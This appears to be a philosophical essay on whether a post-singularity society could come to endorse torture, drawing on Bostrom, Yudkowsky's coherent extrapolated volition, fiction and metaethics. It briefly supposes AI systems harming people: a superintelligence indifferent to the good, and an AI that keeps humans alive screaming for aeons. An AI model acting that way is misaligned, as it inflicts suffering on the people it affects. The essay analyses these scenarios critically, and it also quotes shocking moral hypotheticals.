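# Could a post-singularity society come to endorse torture?

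## The question and what would count as endorsing torture

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines far exceed human intelligence and the world changes in ways people cannot predict. Writers who expect one disagree about what would happen to morality afterwards. Some hope that better minds would hold better moral views. Others think almost any moral view could prevail, including acceptance of torture, perhaps even torture that never ends. The dispute belongs to ethics and metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

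A post-singularity society is the civilisation that would exist after machine intelligence far beyond the human level had transformed the world. Nobody knows who its members would be. *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998) described a new school of thought that gives up the assumption that human nature stays the same. If that school is right, the members could include altered humans, minds copied from brains into computers, and machines with no human ancestor.

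### Two moments in the dispute

In December 1998 Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen and later a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued about this on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Yudkowsky started from the premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is, so people can only assign probabilities to moral claims. He therefore argued for bringing about the singularity and leaving moral questions to the minds it produced. Bostrom (1998) replied that people already know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun.

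Yudkowsky (1998) did not grant even that. He put the probability that such torture is "not right" at 90% or more, which is weaker than calling it wrong, and listed ways the ordinary view could be mistaken. The ultimate good might be intensity of experience, or some kind of thought that pain stimulates. Pain might have no moral weight while the torturer's joy does. God might have chosen everything that happens. He added that he would still cheerfully shoot the torturer. He argued that the reasoning behind a moral claim will bind post-singularity minds too, unless that reasoning is bad. He admitted that minds unbound by morality would be a serious problem, and that he saw no way to find out except to try.

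Bostrom answered that very intelligent humans can be very wicked, and that he did not see why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence (quoted in Yudkowsky, 1998). A superintelligence might understand perfectly well what is good and have no wish to do it. So Bostrom (1998) proposed defining a moral system that places great value on human survival and giving the machine a strong desire to live by it, perhaps with a clause that lets humans or their descendants democratically overrule the other laws. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he again separated moral understanding from motivation, arguing that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, so far as ethics is a cognitive matter, but that its designers would have to specify what it wants.

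If the new minds had announced that torture is fine, the Yudkowsky of 1998 would have taken this as strong evidence that humans had been wrong about torture, unless morality had failed to bind the minds at all. Bostrom could have replied that somebody had built the minds badly.

Yudkowsky soon gave up his side of the argument. In 2004 he called it a philosophical blunder, made at sixteen, that had led him to think one only had to create a powerful self-improving process and let it go. He didn't acknowledge the problem until he was twenty. He replaced his earlier view with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that a superintelligence should act on the wishes humans would have if they knew much more and had thought much more, where those wishes agree.

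Brian Tomasik objected to that proposal in *CEV*, a 2013 essay written from a utilitarian standpoint. Bostrom had worried about machines that lack human values, whereas Tomasik was worried about the human values themselves. He wrote that humanity's values are not his, and that they include those of "people who want to send members of other religions to eternal torture". He hoped that some such wishes would disappear once people learned what they really implied, but he expected others to survive.

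### What torture is, and what it is to endorse it

Philosophers have had some trouble defining torture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* starts from the intentional infliction of extreme physical suffering on a non-consenting, defenceless person. This excludes burning someone with a hot iron by accident, or burning someone who agreed to it or could have fought back. But a woman who bites the face of a man who is raping her may also intentionally cause him excruciating pain that he is helpless against, and she is surely defending herself rather than torturing him. The entry therefore adds that the torturer uses the suffering to curtail the victim's autonomy, and that torturers in general aim to break the victim's will.

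A broader definition suits questions about the far future: torture is the deliberate infliction of extreme suffering on a being that cannot escape it. This drops the word "physical", because a mind running on a computer has no body, and mock execution is already a problem for any purely physical account. It also drops "person", because the victims might be animals or artificial minds. And it leaves out the aims of breaking the victim's will or getting something out of them, because an eternal punishment need not have either aim. The broader definition makes cases like the bite harder to exclude, but the victims in dispute here are helpless for as long as the torturer likes. On the encyclopedia's account, torture can in principle last for the rest of a person's life, which could be a very long time for a mind that does not age.

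To endorse torture is to judge it permissible, required or good. Someone can commit torture while thinking it wrong, and Bostrom's superintelligence that knows what is good but doesn't care would torture without endorsing it. Endorsement also differs from a catastrophe that nobody intends. During the 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose definition of "human" is too rigid. It keeps people alive for googolplexes of years, screaming, and forbids them even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom thought the risk slim. Nobody in this scenario intends or approves of the suffering, so it isn't evidence of where moral opinion might go.

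A person can also endorse torture without thinking well of it. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes the claim that torture is wrong in itself from the claim that no one could ever be justified in using it. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second because they think refraining would sometimes be a much greater evil.

### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) began with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, though in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called what he wants in this sense his volition. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want after specified improvements, of which Yudkowsky named four.

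"Knew more" applies to the example of Fred and the boxes, where we ask what Fred would request if his false beliefs were replaced with true ones. If a man approves of torturing heretics only because he believes that God commands it, and God does not, his approval should disappear once that belief is corrected, just as Fred's request for box A does.

"Thought faster" also covers thinking better. In Yudkowsky's example, a person plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would have found a simpler method after another week of thought.

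The most morally important condition is "were more the people we wished we were." In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts other people. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve, but he also believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred were reduced, as he would wish, he would be horrified at his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. But this correction depends entirely on Fred's own aspirations, and there would be no basis for it if he were proud of his hatred.

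"Had grown up farther together" means that one should extrapolate people in each other's company. Nobody's moral development happens in a padded cell, and Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to take in the social forces that make people nicer. (Social forces can make people crueller too. He allowed that the extrapolated volition might judge some of them not worth including.)

Under the rest of the formula, a superintelligence may act only where people's extrapolated wishes converge, and their wishes about how to do the extrapolation also count. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might prevail over a weak, confused one held by 60%, because agreement is not decided by majority vote.

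Yudkowsky also gave three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, you would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguished from finding it outrageous.

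Yudkowsky's proposal gives our distant future selves strong power to prevent actions but only weak power to prompt them. He supposed that these selves had an 80% chance of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we could grasp. This would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, though probably a good reason to stop people destroying it. By the same rule, an approval of torture that present people could not understand would give a superintelligence little reason to begin torturing, while a distant horror of something we now do would give it considerable reason to stop us. This safeguard is real but weaker than it looks, because later in the same paper Yudkowsky moved his rules about agreement and influence from the core of the proposal to a set of optional additions. He feared that they would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt.

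### What a society will approve and what reflection would approve

People who ask whether the future will accept torture often confuse a prediction of what some actual society will approve with an idealisation of what people today would approve if their thinking went as well as it could. The 1998 dispute was mostly about how actual minds would behave, while Tomasik's objection was about the output of an idealised procedure.

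Yudkowsky meant CEV as a way of asking what future people want, and tried not to treat it as a model of the actual future. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains why an AI could not simply predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years and adopt the answer. The AI's own actions would affect the result, and if it did nothing, everyone might by then have accidentally blissed themselves out while tinkering with their own brains. The account therefore counts only certain kinds of change as progress, such as change that comes from learning facts, weighing more arguments or understanding oneself better.

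The prediction and the idealisation can differ. A society might approve of torture because cruel people won a war and raised everyone else's children, even though no present person would approve of it on reflection. Or present people might come to some grim conclusion if they reflected, but no society ever reaches it because nobody does. History and the distribution of power are evidence mainly about the prediction, while the idealisation depends on moral argument and on what drives people's judgments once their factual mistakes are corrected.

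Views also differ on how much authority the idealisation has. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author treat CEV as a proposal about how to find out what is valuable. They compare it with ideal advisor theories in moral philosophy, which tie what is good for a person to what a better-informed version of that person would want. Arbital goes further and identifies what a speaker means by "right" with the speaker's own extrapolated volition. On that view, if your extrapolated volition approved of torture, torture would be right in your sense of the word. Tomasik would say that such approval counts against the procedure.

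### Five ways to endorse torture

The bare statement that a future society "accepts torture" could describe five quite different opinions. Some people hold four of them today.

Some philosophers think torture can be the lesser evil. The usual example is a captured terrorist who knows where a bomb is and will not talk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who would allow torture in this case are often consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Bentham is the classic source, and Bagaric and Clarke are recent defenders. Other philosophers, including Brecher and Matthews, hold that torture is never justified. A society that allowed torture only in emergencies would be taking a side in a present-day argument.

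Torture can also serve as a threat. In 2002 German police threatened to torture a kidnapper, who then disclosed where the kidnapped child was. Threats appeal to people who would hate to carry them out because, as in this case, they can work without any torture taking place. But a threat works only if its target believes it, and a policy of making believable threats may require a readiness to carry out some of them. Someone who approves of that policy has endorsed torture conditionally.

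Many more people accept that some wrongdoers deserve torture. The United Nations convention against torture lists punishment as one of its four purposes, and traditional doctrines of hell apply the idea without a time limit. Some believers in hell don't endorse torture, because they think hell is a separation from God that the damned choose for themselves. Those who do accept eternal punishment may have only a small group of people in mind. Earls (2021), writing for the Christian survey organisation Lifeway Research, reports that a scholar named Morgan complained that people assume hell is for the extremely evil and not for normal sinners.

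A fourth opinion is that the victim does not count. The endorser agrees that the act would be monstrous if done to one of us but denies that this victim is one of us in the relevant way. Animals are the obvious present example, though an imperfect one. A reader who replied to Tomasik observed that the same public buys meat from farms where animals lead awful lives and passes laws against cruelty to animals. Farmers mostly do not aim to cause the suffering, so much of it falls outside the strict definition of torture. The attitude is still common, and artificial minds would greatly increase the number of beings it could apply to.

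The remaining view is that torture is good in itself, whatever the victim has done and whatever follows. Yudkowsky's suggestion that intensity of experience might be the ultimate good is a version of this view, though he said only that he could not rule it out. Sadists enjoy torture, but they need not think it is good. A consequentialist who thinks the pleasure of many sadists outweighs one victim's pain does not hold this view either, because he still counts the pain as bad.

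So a claim that morality will diverge from ours needs to specify which opinion would change, who would suffer, and for how long. A society that tortured a terrorist for an hour would have moved very little from current opinion. One that tormented ordinary offenders forever would be extending an existing religious doctrine, though most believers leave that punishment to God. Bostrom's original example is much further from current opinion. Five days after first using it, Bostrom (1998) wrote that almost all reasonable people agree it is wrong to torture the innocent for a little fun, and that if ethics contains objective truths, this is fairly surely one of them. Asked why he was so confident, he pointed partly to how English speakers use the word "wrong", which seems to denote acts of that kind. If he is right about the word, a society that called such torture permissible would either be mistaken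 or mean something different by "wrong".

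## The argument that better knowledge will change moral views beyond recognition

Bostrom thought it fairly certain that torturing the innocent for a little fun is wrong. But people in other centuries felt just as certain of moral claims that hardly anyone now accepts, and a simple argument about the future starts from there:

1. Moral views that are ordinary today would shock people who lived a few centuries ago.
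2. Part of the change came from learning facts and hearing arguments.
3. Nothing marks the present as the point where this process ends.
4. A post-singularity society would know far more than we do and would have thought for far longer.
5. So its morality will shock us, perhaps so much that we would not recognise it as morality.

Yudkowsky made a version of this argument in his 2004 paper on CEV. He asked how America in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery had ended. Other people would have been horrified that federal law imposed on every state a few white people's opinion that black people were people. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He also imagined someone from 1800 watching *The Matrix*, or scantily clad dancers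 on MTV. Even a shorter gap can make people seem strange, since the characters in 1950s films struck him as stranger than most of the aliens in films from the time he was writing.

He concluded that "something about humanity's post-Singularity future will horrify us", and said this was guaranteed because things will get better. He suggested that six-year-olds might be above the age of consent, humanity might abandon private property, rape might be legal, or everyone might have to become an upload, a mind running on a computer, whether they like it or not. He was asking whether the past should have a veto over the future, and wanted examples that would shock his readers. He plainly did not mean the list as a forecast, since another of his suggestions involves tentacle monsters and Japanese school uniforms.

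A pattern in history can make future moral shocks likely, but "guaranteed" is too strong, because a sufficiently powerful society might be able to stop its values from changing.

Step 2 connects the argument to knowledge, but the American comparison only partly supports it. Arguments helped persuade people that slavery was wrong, but ending it in the United States took a civil war, and MTV did not become acceptable because someone discovered a new fact. Step 3 is easier to defend. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell argue that because people can be wrong about morality, we should be wary of any account of progress whose content is fixed in advance. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. Whatever we told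 it today could look just as regrettable in a million years.

### How knowledge could remove a cruel wish

Yudkowsky left Fred's plan to murder Steve out of Fred's volition, and the example shows why learning alone may not be enough. If Fred could look inside his own mind, he would learn that his real motive is one his principles forbid. But he would still hate Steve, because knowing about a feeling doesn't remove it. The extrapolation therefore also has to reduce his hatred, in line with his hope of one day hating nobody.

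However, Fred hopes to become one of the celestial beings of pure energy that people on his island talk about, and these beings are a myth. Yudkowsky stipulated that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years even after he learned this. The case depends on this stipulation. If Fred wanted to stop hating only because celestial beings don't hate, correcting his beliefs would have removed his reason to be kind, and his wish to murder might have survived the extrapolation.

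Yudkowsky counted this as a medium-distance extrapolation, but he suspected it would seem as ordinary as Fred's regret at picking the wrong box if people routinely edited their own minds.

Arbital gives two milder examples, in which one person learns about the world and another about himself. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, apparently out of goodness, might stop after seeing a printout of his emotions and noticing how bitter he feels towards people who wear them.

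Both kinds of learning could change a wish to torture. Suppose a man wants prisoners tortured and says it deters crime. If he learned that it deters nobody, he would lose his stated reason. If he then saw that he had really wanted it out of malice, and he disapproved of malice, he would lose that reason too. In all these examples knowledge makes people less cruel. This is a difficulty for anyone who expects better knowledge to lead to torture, because they are relying on the same mechanism.

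But Yudkowsky chose Fred's character, so the case can't show how many people are like him. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that most people lack the wish to be better, and said the wish looks culturally universal, but he called this reasoning worthless because it rested on intuition. The procedure can also make someone more willing to torture. Suppose an official cannot bring himself to torture a captive, but thinks this is mere squeamishness and wishes he were tougher. The procedure would weaken his reluctance because he disowns it.

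### Two societies in fiction

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a novella he wrote partly to illustrate points about metaethics. In the story, a human starship meets two alien species, and the humans themselves have changed by then.

In the chapter *Interlude with the Confessor* (Yudkowsky, 2009), the ship's leader, Akon, talks to the Confessor, an adviser more than five hundred years old. The Confessor mentions that non-consensual sex was once illegal. Akon has heard of the old law and assumes everyone was glad to be rid of it, because sex must have been boring before. The Confessor replies that when the younger generation legalised rape, his own generation thought the future had gone wrong. They still controlled much of the world's capital and nearly tried to overthrow the government. Akon wonders what disaster they could have feared and asks how much money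 the Confessor lost betting on it. The Confessor says Akon would never understand, and agrees that people like himself must not make decisions for humankind.

Many readers were unhappy with this example, and some tried to work out what the future humans had legalised. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he thought of the boundaries of consent as redrawn rather than gone. People would still share some things, perhaps including kisses, only with those they chose, and sex would no longer carry today's threat of injury and death. On this reading, the later society accepts an act that has the same name as one of our crimes but does much less harm. That could happen to many crimes, but not to torture as defined here. If future people were so altered that the rack didn't hurt them, a society that allowed the rack would not be endorsing torture.

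*The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a harder test, the Babyeaters, a crystalline species whose ancestors began farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees. Each parent had far too many offspring to feed. The adults kept the young in a communal pen and ate most of them, so that the survivors got more food and attention. Nobody could gain by secretly sparing his own children, because the tribe punished merciful parents as traitors. Later the species evolved honour and friendship from the emotions that had enforced the killing, and its word for "good" literally means "to eat children".

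The children are old enough to talk. They protest as the adults catch them, and they die in agony in their parents' stomachs. The parents love their children and consider overcoming that love the holiest sacrifice.

Learning did change the Babyeaters. Until they discovered the scientific method, they fought wars of extermination because they believed that anyone who held a wrong view deserved to die. Science gave them the idea of a reasonable mistake, one made for lack of evidence rather than because of an inherent flaw. In their last war, those who accepted science killed those who did not. They later became able to alter themselves so that each parent had a single child, which would have removed the original reason for killing their children, but they chose not to do so.

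Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, called the alien Babyeaters' civilisation peaceful, scientific and "undeniably moral", and noted that the human crew struggles to explain why eating babies is wrong. When a crew member asks whether they could persuade the aliens, the Confessor is doubtful because, in his view, the Babyeaters are not asking the question that humans ask when they ask what is right.

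If the story is coherent, a species can have science, art and lasting peace and still approve of something very close to torture, so advanced knowledge doesn't logically rule out approval of torture. The story can't show whether such a species is at all likely, because Yudkowsky was free to invent whatever evolutionary history he needed. The Babyeaters also held their cruel value before they learned anything. They show knowledge failing to remove a cruelty, whereas the historical argument depends on knowledge leading people to accept one they had rejected.

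The other alien species, the Superhappies, have done away with pain and have the best technology of the three. In *The Super Happy People* (Yudkowsky, 2009), they say they want to respect the Babyeaters' choices, but they find the children's fate unacceptable because the children are unwilling victims. They are also appalled that humans only partly numb the pain when a ten-year-old breaks a finger. The advanced society's moral views are shocking in this story too, but because it tolerates less suffering than we do.

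### Whether past shocks point towards torture

When Yudkowsky wrote about how moral growth might shock us, he was mainly thinking of later societies forbidding what we permit. He expected our descendants to discover that some normal practice of ours is a crime against humanity, as slavery was. His examples were sending children to school, keeping chimpanzees in cages, buying mass-manufactured tools, not knowing the basic laws of physics, and living without "sandestins", his name for something we don't yet know about. Shocks of this kind don't support the idea that the future will endorse torture, because that would mean permitting something we forbid.

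To endorse torture, a society would have to permit something we forbid. Americans did come to permit things that would have horrified people in 1800, most clearly interracial marriage, but legalizing it let willing couples marry and made nobody suffer against their will. One reader of the Confessor's chapter found the example of rape problematic for a similar reason, observing that many modern practices that offended past generations involved allowing more rights. Legal rape and compulsory uploading, both on Yudkowsky's list of possible horrors, impose something on unwilling people, and his comparison of 1800 with 2000 includes no precedent for that.

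The answer depends on which historical pattern we project forward. If the pattern is that morality keeps changing, we should expect some future moral views to shock us. If it is that people keep approving less of cruelty, we should expect future societies to accept less torture than we do, and history is evidence against the claim that they will come to endorse it.

A fair amount of evidence supports the narrower pattern. *The Expanding Circle* (2026), a blog post, points out that most of the world treated enslaved people as property in 1800, and that women, who once had no legal standing, can now own property and vote. As late as the 1960s, a married woman in France needed her husband's permission to open a bank account. *Whither Moral Progress?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) adds that burning a cat alive was once a popular entertainment. The record on torture itself needs separate study, but a trend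 away from treating people as property and burning animals for entertainment is at least relevant to it.

The trend is less reassuring than the list suggests. *The Expanding Circle* acknowledges "catastrophic reversals" along the way. We can average these out when asking where morality is heading over centuries, but not when asking whether some future society will ever endorse torture, because each reversal is a case of what we are worried about. A long-run average also does little for the people who live through a reversal.

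Writers also tend to choose examples that fit their argument. The essayist Gwern argued in *The Narrowing Circle* that modern ethics excludes as many beings as it includes. Ancient societies gave enormous moral weight to supernatural beings and sacred places, nearly all of which have since lost it. An ancient visitor might find our neglect of the gods as monstrous as anything on Yudkowsky's list. People call it progress when moral concern expands, but when it contracts they say the contraction doesn't count because what they excluded never existed.

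Most modern readers will answer that the gods don't exist, so nobody suffers from the neglect. I think this answer is right about gods, but the same kind of answer could be wrong about other beings. A society that wrongly concluded that some artificial minds felt nothing would also describe excluding them as correcting a factual mistake. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* adds that people have sometimes given beings negative weight, treating the destruction of insect plagues or enemy soldiers as good. A being can therefore be inside the circle of people's attention and still be a target. The relevant question for torture is whether people have become less willing to hurt beings they know can suffer, and counting who is in the circle doesn't answer it.

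### Progress judged from its own endpoint

Moral progress may be an illusion. *Whither Moral Progress?* refers to an imaginary dialogue in which Obert argues that moral progress has happened, citing free speech, democracy and the end of slavery. Subhan replies that if you measure progress only by comparison with your own views, a society whose moral views changed at random would also seem to have progressed.

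A small calculation shows why. Treat a society's moral views as a point in a space with one dimension for each moral question. In each generation the point takes a random step, independent of earlier steps and with no preferred direction, whose average squared length is s². The expected squared distance between the views of generation t and those of the latest generation, T, is then

(T − t) × s².

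The figure is 10s² ten generations back, 5s² five generations back, and zero for the present. Someone in generation T who takes his own views to be the truth will, on average, see his ancestors' views getting steadily closer to it. His descendants will see the same pattern, whatever views they end up holding.

The same formula applies to the future, so the expected squared distance between our views and those held ten generations from now is also 10s². If views drift, we should expect future views to shock us even if nobody learns anything. People can therefore accept the original argument's conclusion without accepting that better knowledge would cause the change.

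Drift can even produce real trends. If each step tends to continue in the direction of the one before, a society could become gentler for two centuries and then grow crueler, so a trend of that length would not show that it had a lasting cause.

Yudkowsky considered the reply that people don't automatically assume their own morality is the best possible. This answers the crudest version of the objection, since someone who suspects that his own society is barbaric is not simply judging the past by present standards. But it doesn't show him which changes would be moral improvements.

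A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Seq Rerun Whither Moral Progress* suggested consistency as a standard for moral progress. People's capacity for abstract reasoning is growing, and they want their morality to be consistent. Once they see that two acts are alike, they want to judge both the same way or find a difference that justifies judging them differently. Our ancestors would mostly have agreed with this standard, so a society that meets it better has improved by their standards as well as its own. But a society can become more consistent by accepting both acts as easily as by rejecting both, so moral change toward greater consistency may not make it kinder.

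The case of slavery suggests a better reply. Enslaved people in 1800 could already have explained what was wrong with it, so we don't need the moral views of 2000 to judge it. Their judgment was a standard available at the time, and later opinion moved towards it. Torture does badly in any century when judged by the people subjected to it, since they suffer extremely and cannot leave.

The Babyeaters show how a society can lose sight of this. Only about one child in a hundred survives to adulthood, and the survivors write the books. Having survived the winnowing, they find it noble, and the children who protested are no longer alive to disagree. A society that tortured beings who never got a say could approve of its own history in the same way.

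If moral change were a random walk, the recent trend would be less reassuring than the optimists suppose. A society that already rejects most torture could become much more accepting of it but only slightly less, so a large random change in its attitude would more likely be towards torture than away from it. But the society's approval would not be evidence that torture was acceptable, since neither learning nor argument would have produced it.

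## Whether reflection corrects cruel values or only makes them consistent

People who reject torture can dismiss the approval of a society that merely drifted into it, but they would find it harder to dismiss approval from people who knew the facts and had thought carefully for a very long time. Whether careful thinking could lead people to approve of torture depends on how much it can change the values they start with.

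### Two runs of reflective equilibrium

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the dominant method in moral philosophy is to adjust one's judgments and general principles until the two agree. The political philosopher John Rawls called the end state reflective equilibrium.

The inputs are considered judgments, which a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not scared or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls also let people discard judgments they hold with little confidence. Most defenders of the method do not also exclude unjustified beliefs at the start, because they think working out which beliefs are justified is part of the method's purpose.

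The person then looks for principles that would explain her judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she may revise either. In the wide form of the method, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant psychology or economics. Her starting judgments get at most a weak presumption in their favour, so her moral views could change radically. She stops when her judgments, principles and background beliefs fit together. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider all the relevant arguments, though a post-singularity mind could presumably consider many more than we can.

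Suppose a woman holds the ordinary views that it is wrong to torture a prisoner for amusement, but fine for a doctor to hurt a patient while setting a bone and fine to boil lobsters alive. She tries the principle that nobody should ever cause severe pain. That would condemn the doctor, so she amends it to allow pain that benefits the one who feels it. Suppose she then learns that lobsters feel pain. She looks for a difference that would justify an exception for them, finds none that convinces her, and stops boiling them. Reflection has made her kinder by extending to lobsters a concern she already had.

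Suppose a man firmly approves of cruelty to foreigners but thinks it wrong to hurt his own family. He knows that foreigners feel pain just as his family do, and that is why he wants to hurt them. He tries the principle that suffering is good, which fits his judgment about foreigners but not the one about his family. He could remove the inconsistency by sparing foreigners, hurting his family, or deciding that being foreign justifies treating them differently. Under the method, he keeps whichever judgments still convince him most after he has heard the arguments. If those are the ones about foreigners, his views become consistent but he remains as cruel as before.

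The rule of discarding judgments held with little confidence could make this worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who also has some weakly held judgments in favour of equality and liberty. If he discards those judgments, he never finds out whether good arguments would have supported them. The cruel man could discard an occasional twinge of pity in the same way.

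Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised this kind of objection in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone whose considered judgment is that killing at random is morally required. He can follow the method perfectly and still reach a view that seems plainly unreasonable, which suggests that it also matters whether his starting judgments were reasonable.

The encyclopedia collects several answers from defenders. T. M. Scanlon says we needn't conclude that someone is justified in the result just because he has searched conscientiously for equilibrium. We can look for the point where his reasoning diverged from ours and ask who chose better there. Another defender compares the killer to a scientist with an unshakable commitment to creationism, whose bad results don't discredit scientific procedure. Baumberger and Brun define equilibrium so that enough of the final commitments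 must have some credibility apart from how well they fit together.

These answers explain why nobody has to defer to the killer, but they would probably not change his mind. They rely on our judgment of which starting points are credible, and he would judge differently. *Reflective equilibrium and moral objectivity* (2017) describes a long-standing charge that the method either leads to relativism or is intuitionism in disguise. The charge persists because relativism follows if the killer's equilibrium is as good as ours, and if ours is better, something other than equilibrium makes it better.

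Real people may not reflect even this well. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people mostly jump to moral conclusions by emotional intuition and then argue for them as a lawyer would. Haidt allows that reasoning can work when people have enough time and processing capacity, want to be accurate, and have no prior judgment to defend. A post-singularity mind would have the time and capacity, but those wouldn't make it want to be accurate about torture or rid it of a view it already wanted to defend. It might only become better at arguing for that view.

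### The coherent Caligula

Philosophers have also imagined cruel people whose values, unlike those of the cruel man with a family, are already consistent. In *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), Gibbard describes a thoroughly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer. He has no false beliefs, makes no logical errors, and pursues his aim efficiently. In 2009, Sharon Street called such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics" and used them to argue that what matters is contingent, because it depends on what a creature already values.

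Fred gave up murdering Steve because he wished to be free of hatred. Caligula has no such wish, so more self-knowledge gives him no reason to stop, and knowing more about his victims only makes him better at hurting them.

Gibbard holds that two people can agree on all the facts of science and still disagree morally, even if neither is ignorant, illogical or confused about the concepts. He explains this by treating moral judgments as something like plans. Thinking an act is wrong means, roughly, thinking that it warrants guilt in the person who does it and resentment in others. So when we call Caligula wrong, we are deciding how to feel about what he does, and we can do that without first finding a factual mistake in his thinking. Gibbard gives the wrongness of torturing people for fun as an example of a moral truth too clear to need stating.

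On this account Caligula need not endorse torture, since he might want people to suffer while having no views about guilt or resentment. Arbital describes a machine like this, which cares only about making paperclips. No moral argument would move it, yet it makes no error and doesn't disagree with us about what is right, because it isn't trying to answer that question. Arbital concludes that we should give up the idea that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade every agent. A society of such Caligulas would be dreadful, but it would not be evidence of where moral opinion was heading. To count as endorsing torture, its members would have to blame one another and argue about what to do, as the Babyeaters do.

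The coherent Caligula is only hypothetical. Many actual torturers want to be respected, or to think themselves just, and someone arguing against torture can appeal to these wishes. Several philosophers go further and argue that even Caligula must be making some mistake.

### Korsgaard: valuing anything means valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard's argument belongs to a family of views called constitutivism, which *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) defines as deriving moral reasons or norms from facts about the nature of agency. In her 1996 book *The Sources of Normativity*, it runs roughly as follows:

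1. A creature that can reflect does not simply act on a desire. It has to decide whether the desire gives it a reason.
2. What it accepts as a reason depends on how it values itself, for example as a parent, a soldier or an emperor.
3. It could give up any of these roles, but it needs some role or other, because it is a reflective creature that cannot act without reasons.
4. So if it values any role, it must value being a creature of this kind. Korsgaard calls this valuing its humanity.
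5. Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. If my humanity gives me reasons, yours gives me reasons too.
6. So anyone who values anything must value the humanity of everyone.

If the argument works, Caligula is inconsistent after all, because he values being a tormentor, which commits him to valuing the capacity to value things, and his victims also have that capacity.

Step 4 is open to doubt because a person can need something in order to value other things without valuing it in the same way. A man needs a working liver to love his children, but he doesn't have to value his liver as he values them. Step 5 has drawn more criticism. Korsgaard supports it with Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was private in principle. Caligula can agree that reasons are public in the sense that anyone can understand them. He understands that his victim has a reason to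 want the torture to stop, and he enjoys knowing it. Korsgaard's argument requires him to treat that reason as one of his own, and it is hard to see how understanding it could force him to.

Gibbard offered the coherent Caligula as a counterexample to Korsgaard. The example alone can't refute her, since she would say that Caligula only seems coherent. But someone who claims that he contradicts himself should be able to say where, and the best candidate is step 5.

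Suppose Korsgaard is right. The version of constitutivism considered in the 2016 paper is meant to support requirements not to interfere with other people's rational agency. Torture interferes with it about as badly as anything can, but animals and simple artificial minds may have no rational agency, so protecting them takes further premises. In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, Cummiskey (2011) praises her account of why morality is rationally necessary and examines her reason for rejecting theories that judge acts by their results. If that rejection fails, a Caligula persuaded by her account would have to stop torturing for pleasure but could still torture one person to spare many others.

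### Smith: rational agents would agree

In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith argues that you have a reason to do something if you would want yourself to do it were you fully rational, with true beliefs and maximally coherent and unified desires. He adds that we talk about reasons as if they were the same for everyone. If two people argue over whether there is a reason to spare a prisoner, they think they are contradicting each other, not describing two different idealised selves who could both be right. Smith concludes that talk of reasons presupposes that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation. He took some encouragement from the fact that people had partly settled old disputes, such as the one over slavery, by argument.

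However, people can presuppose something false. Smith accepts that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no reasons in his sense. The historical cases are also weaker evidence than they look. Most of the people who argued about slavery already had much in common, including a wish to appear just, so these cases don't show that argument would persuade someone who shared none of it.

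A more demanding definition of rationality could secure agreement. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes a later paper in which Smith denies any clear line between principles of rationality that govern only how we reason and those that also govern what we may want. If wanting others to suffer for its own sake is irrational, then fully rational people won't want it. But Caligula can accept that he is irrational in this sense and carry on, because this irrationality doesn't interfere with anything he cares about.

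### Parfit: agony gives everyone a reason

Derek Parfit thought that some desires are irrational because of what they are desires for. His best-known example is a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. The man dislikes pain in the ordinary way, including on Tuesdays, but never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday, and no false belief explains his choice. If he is irrational because of what he wants, Caligula might be irrational for the same reason.

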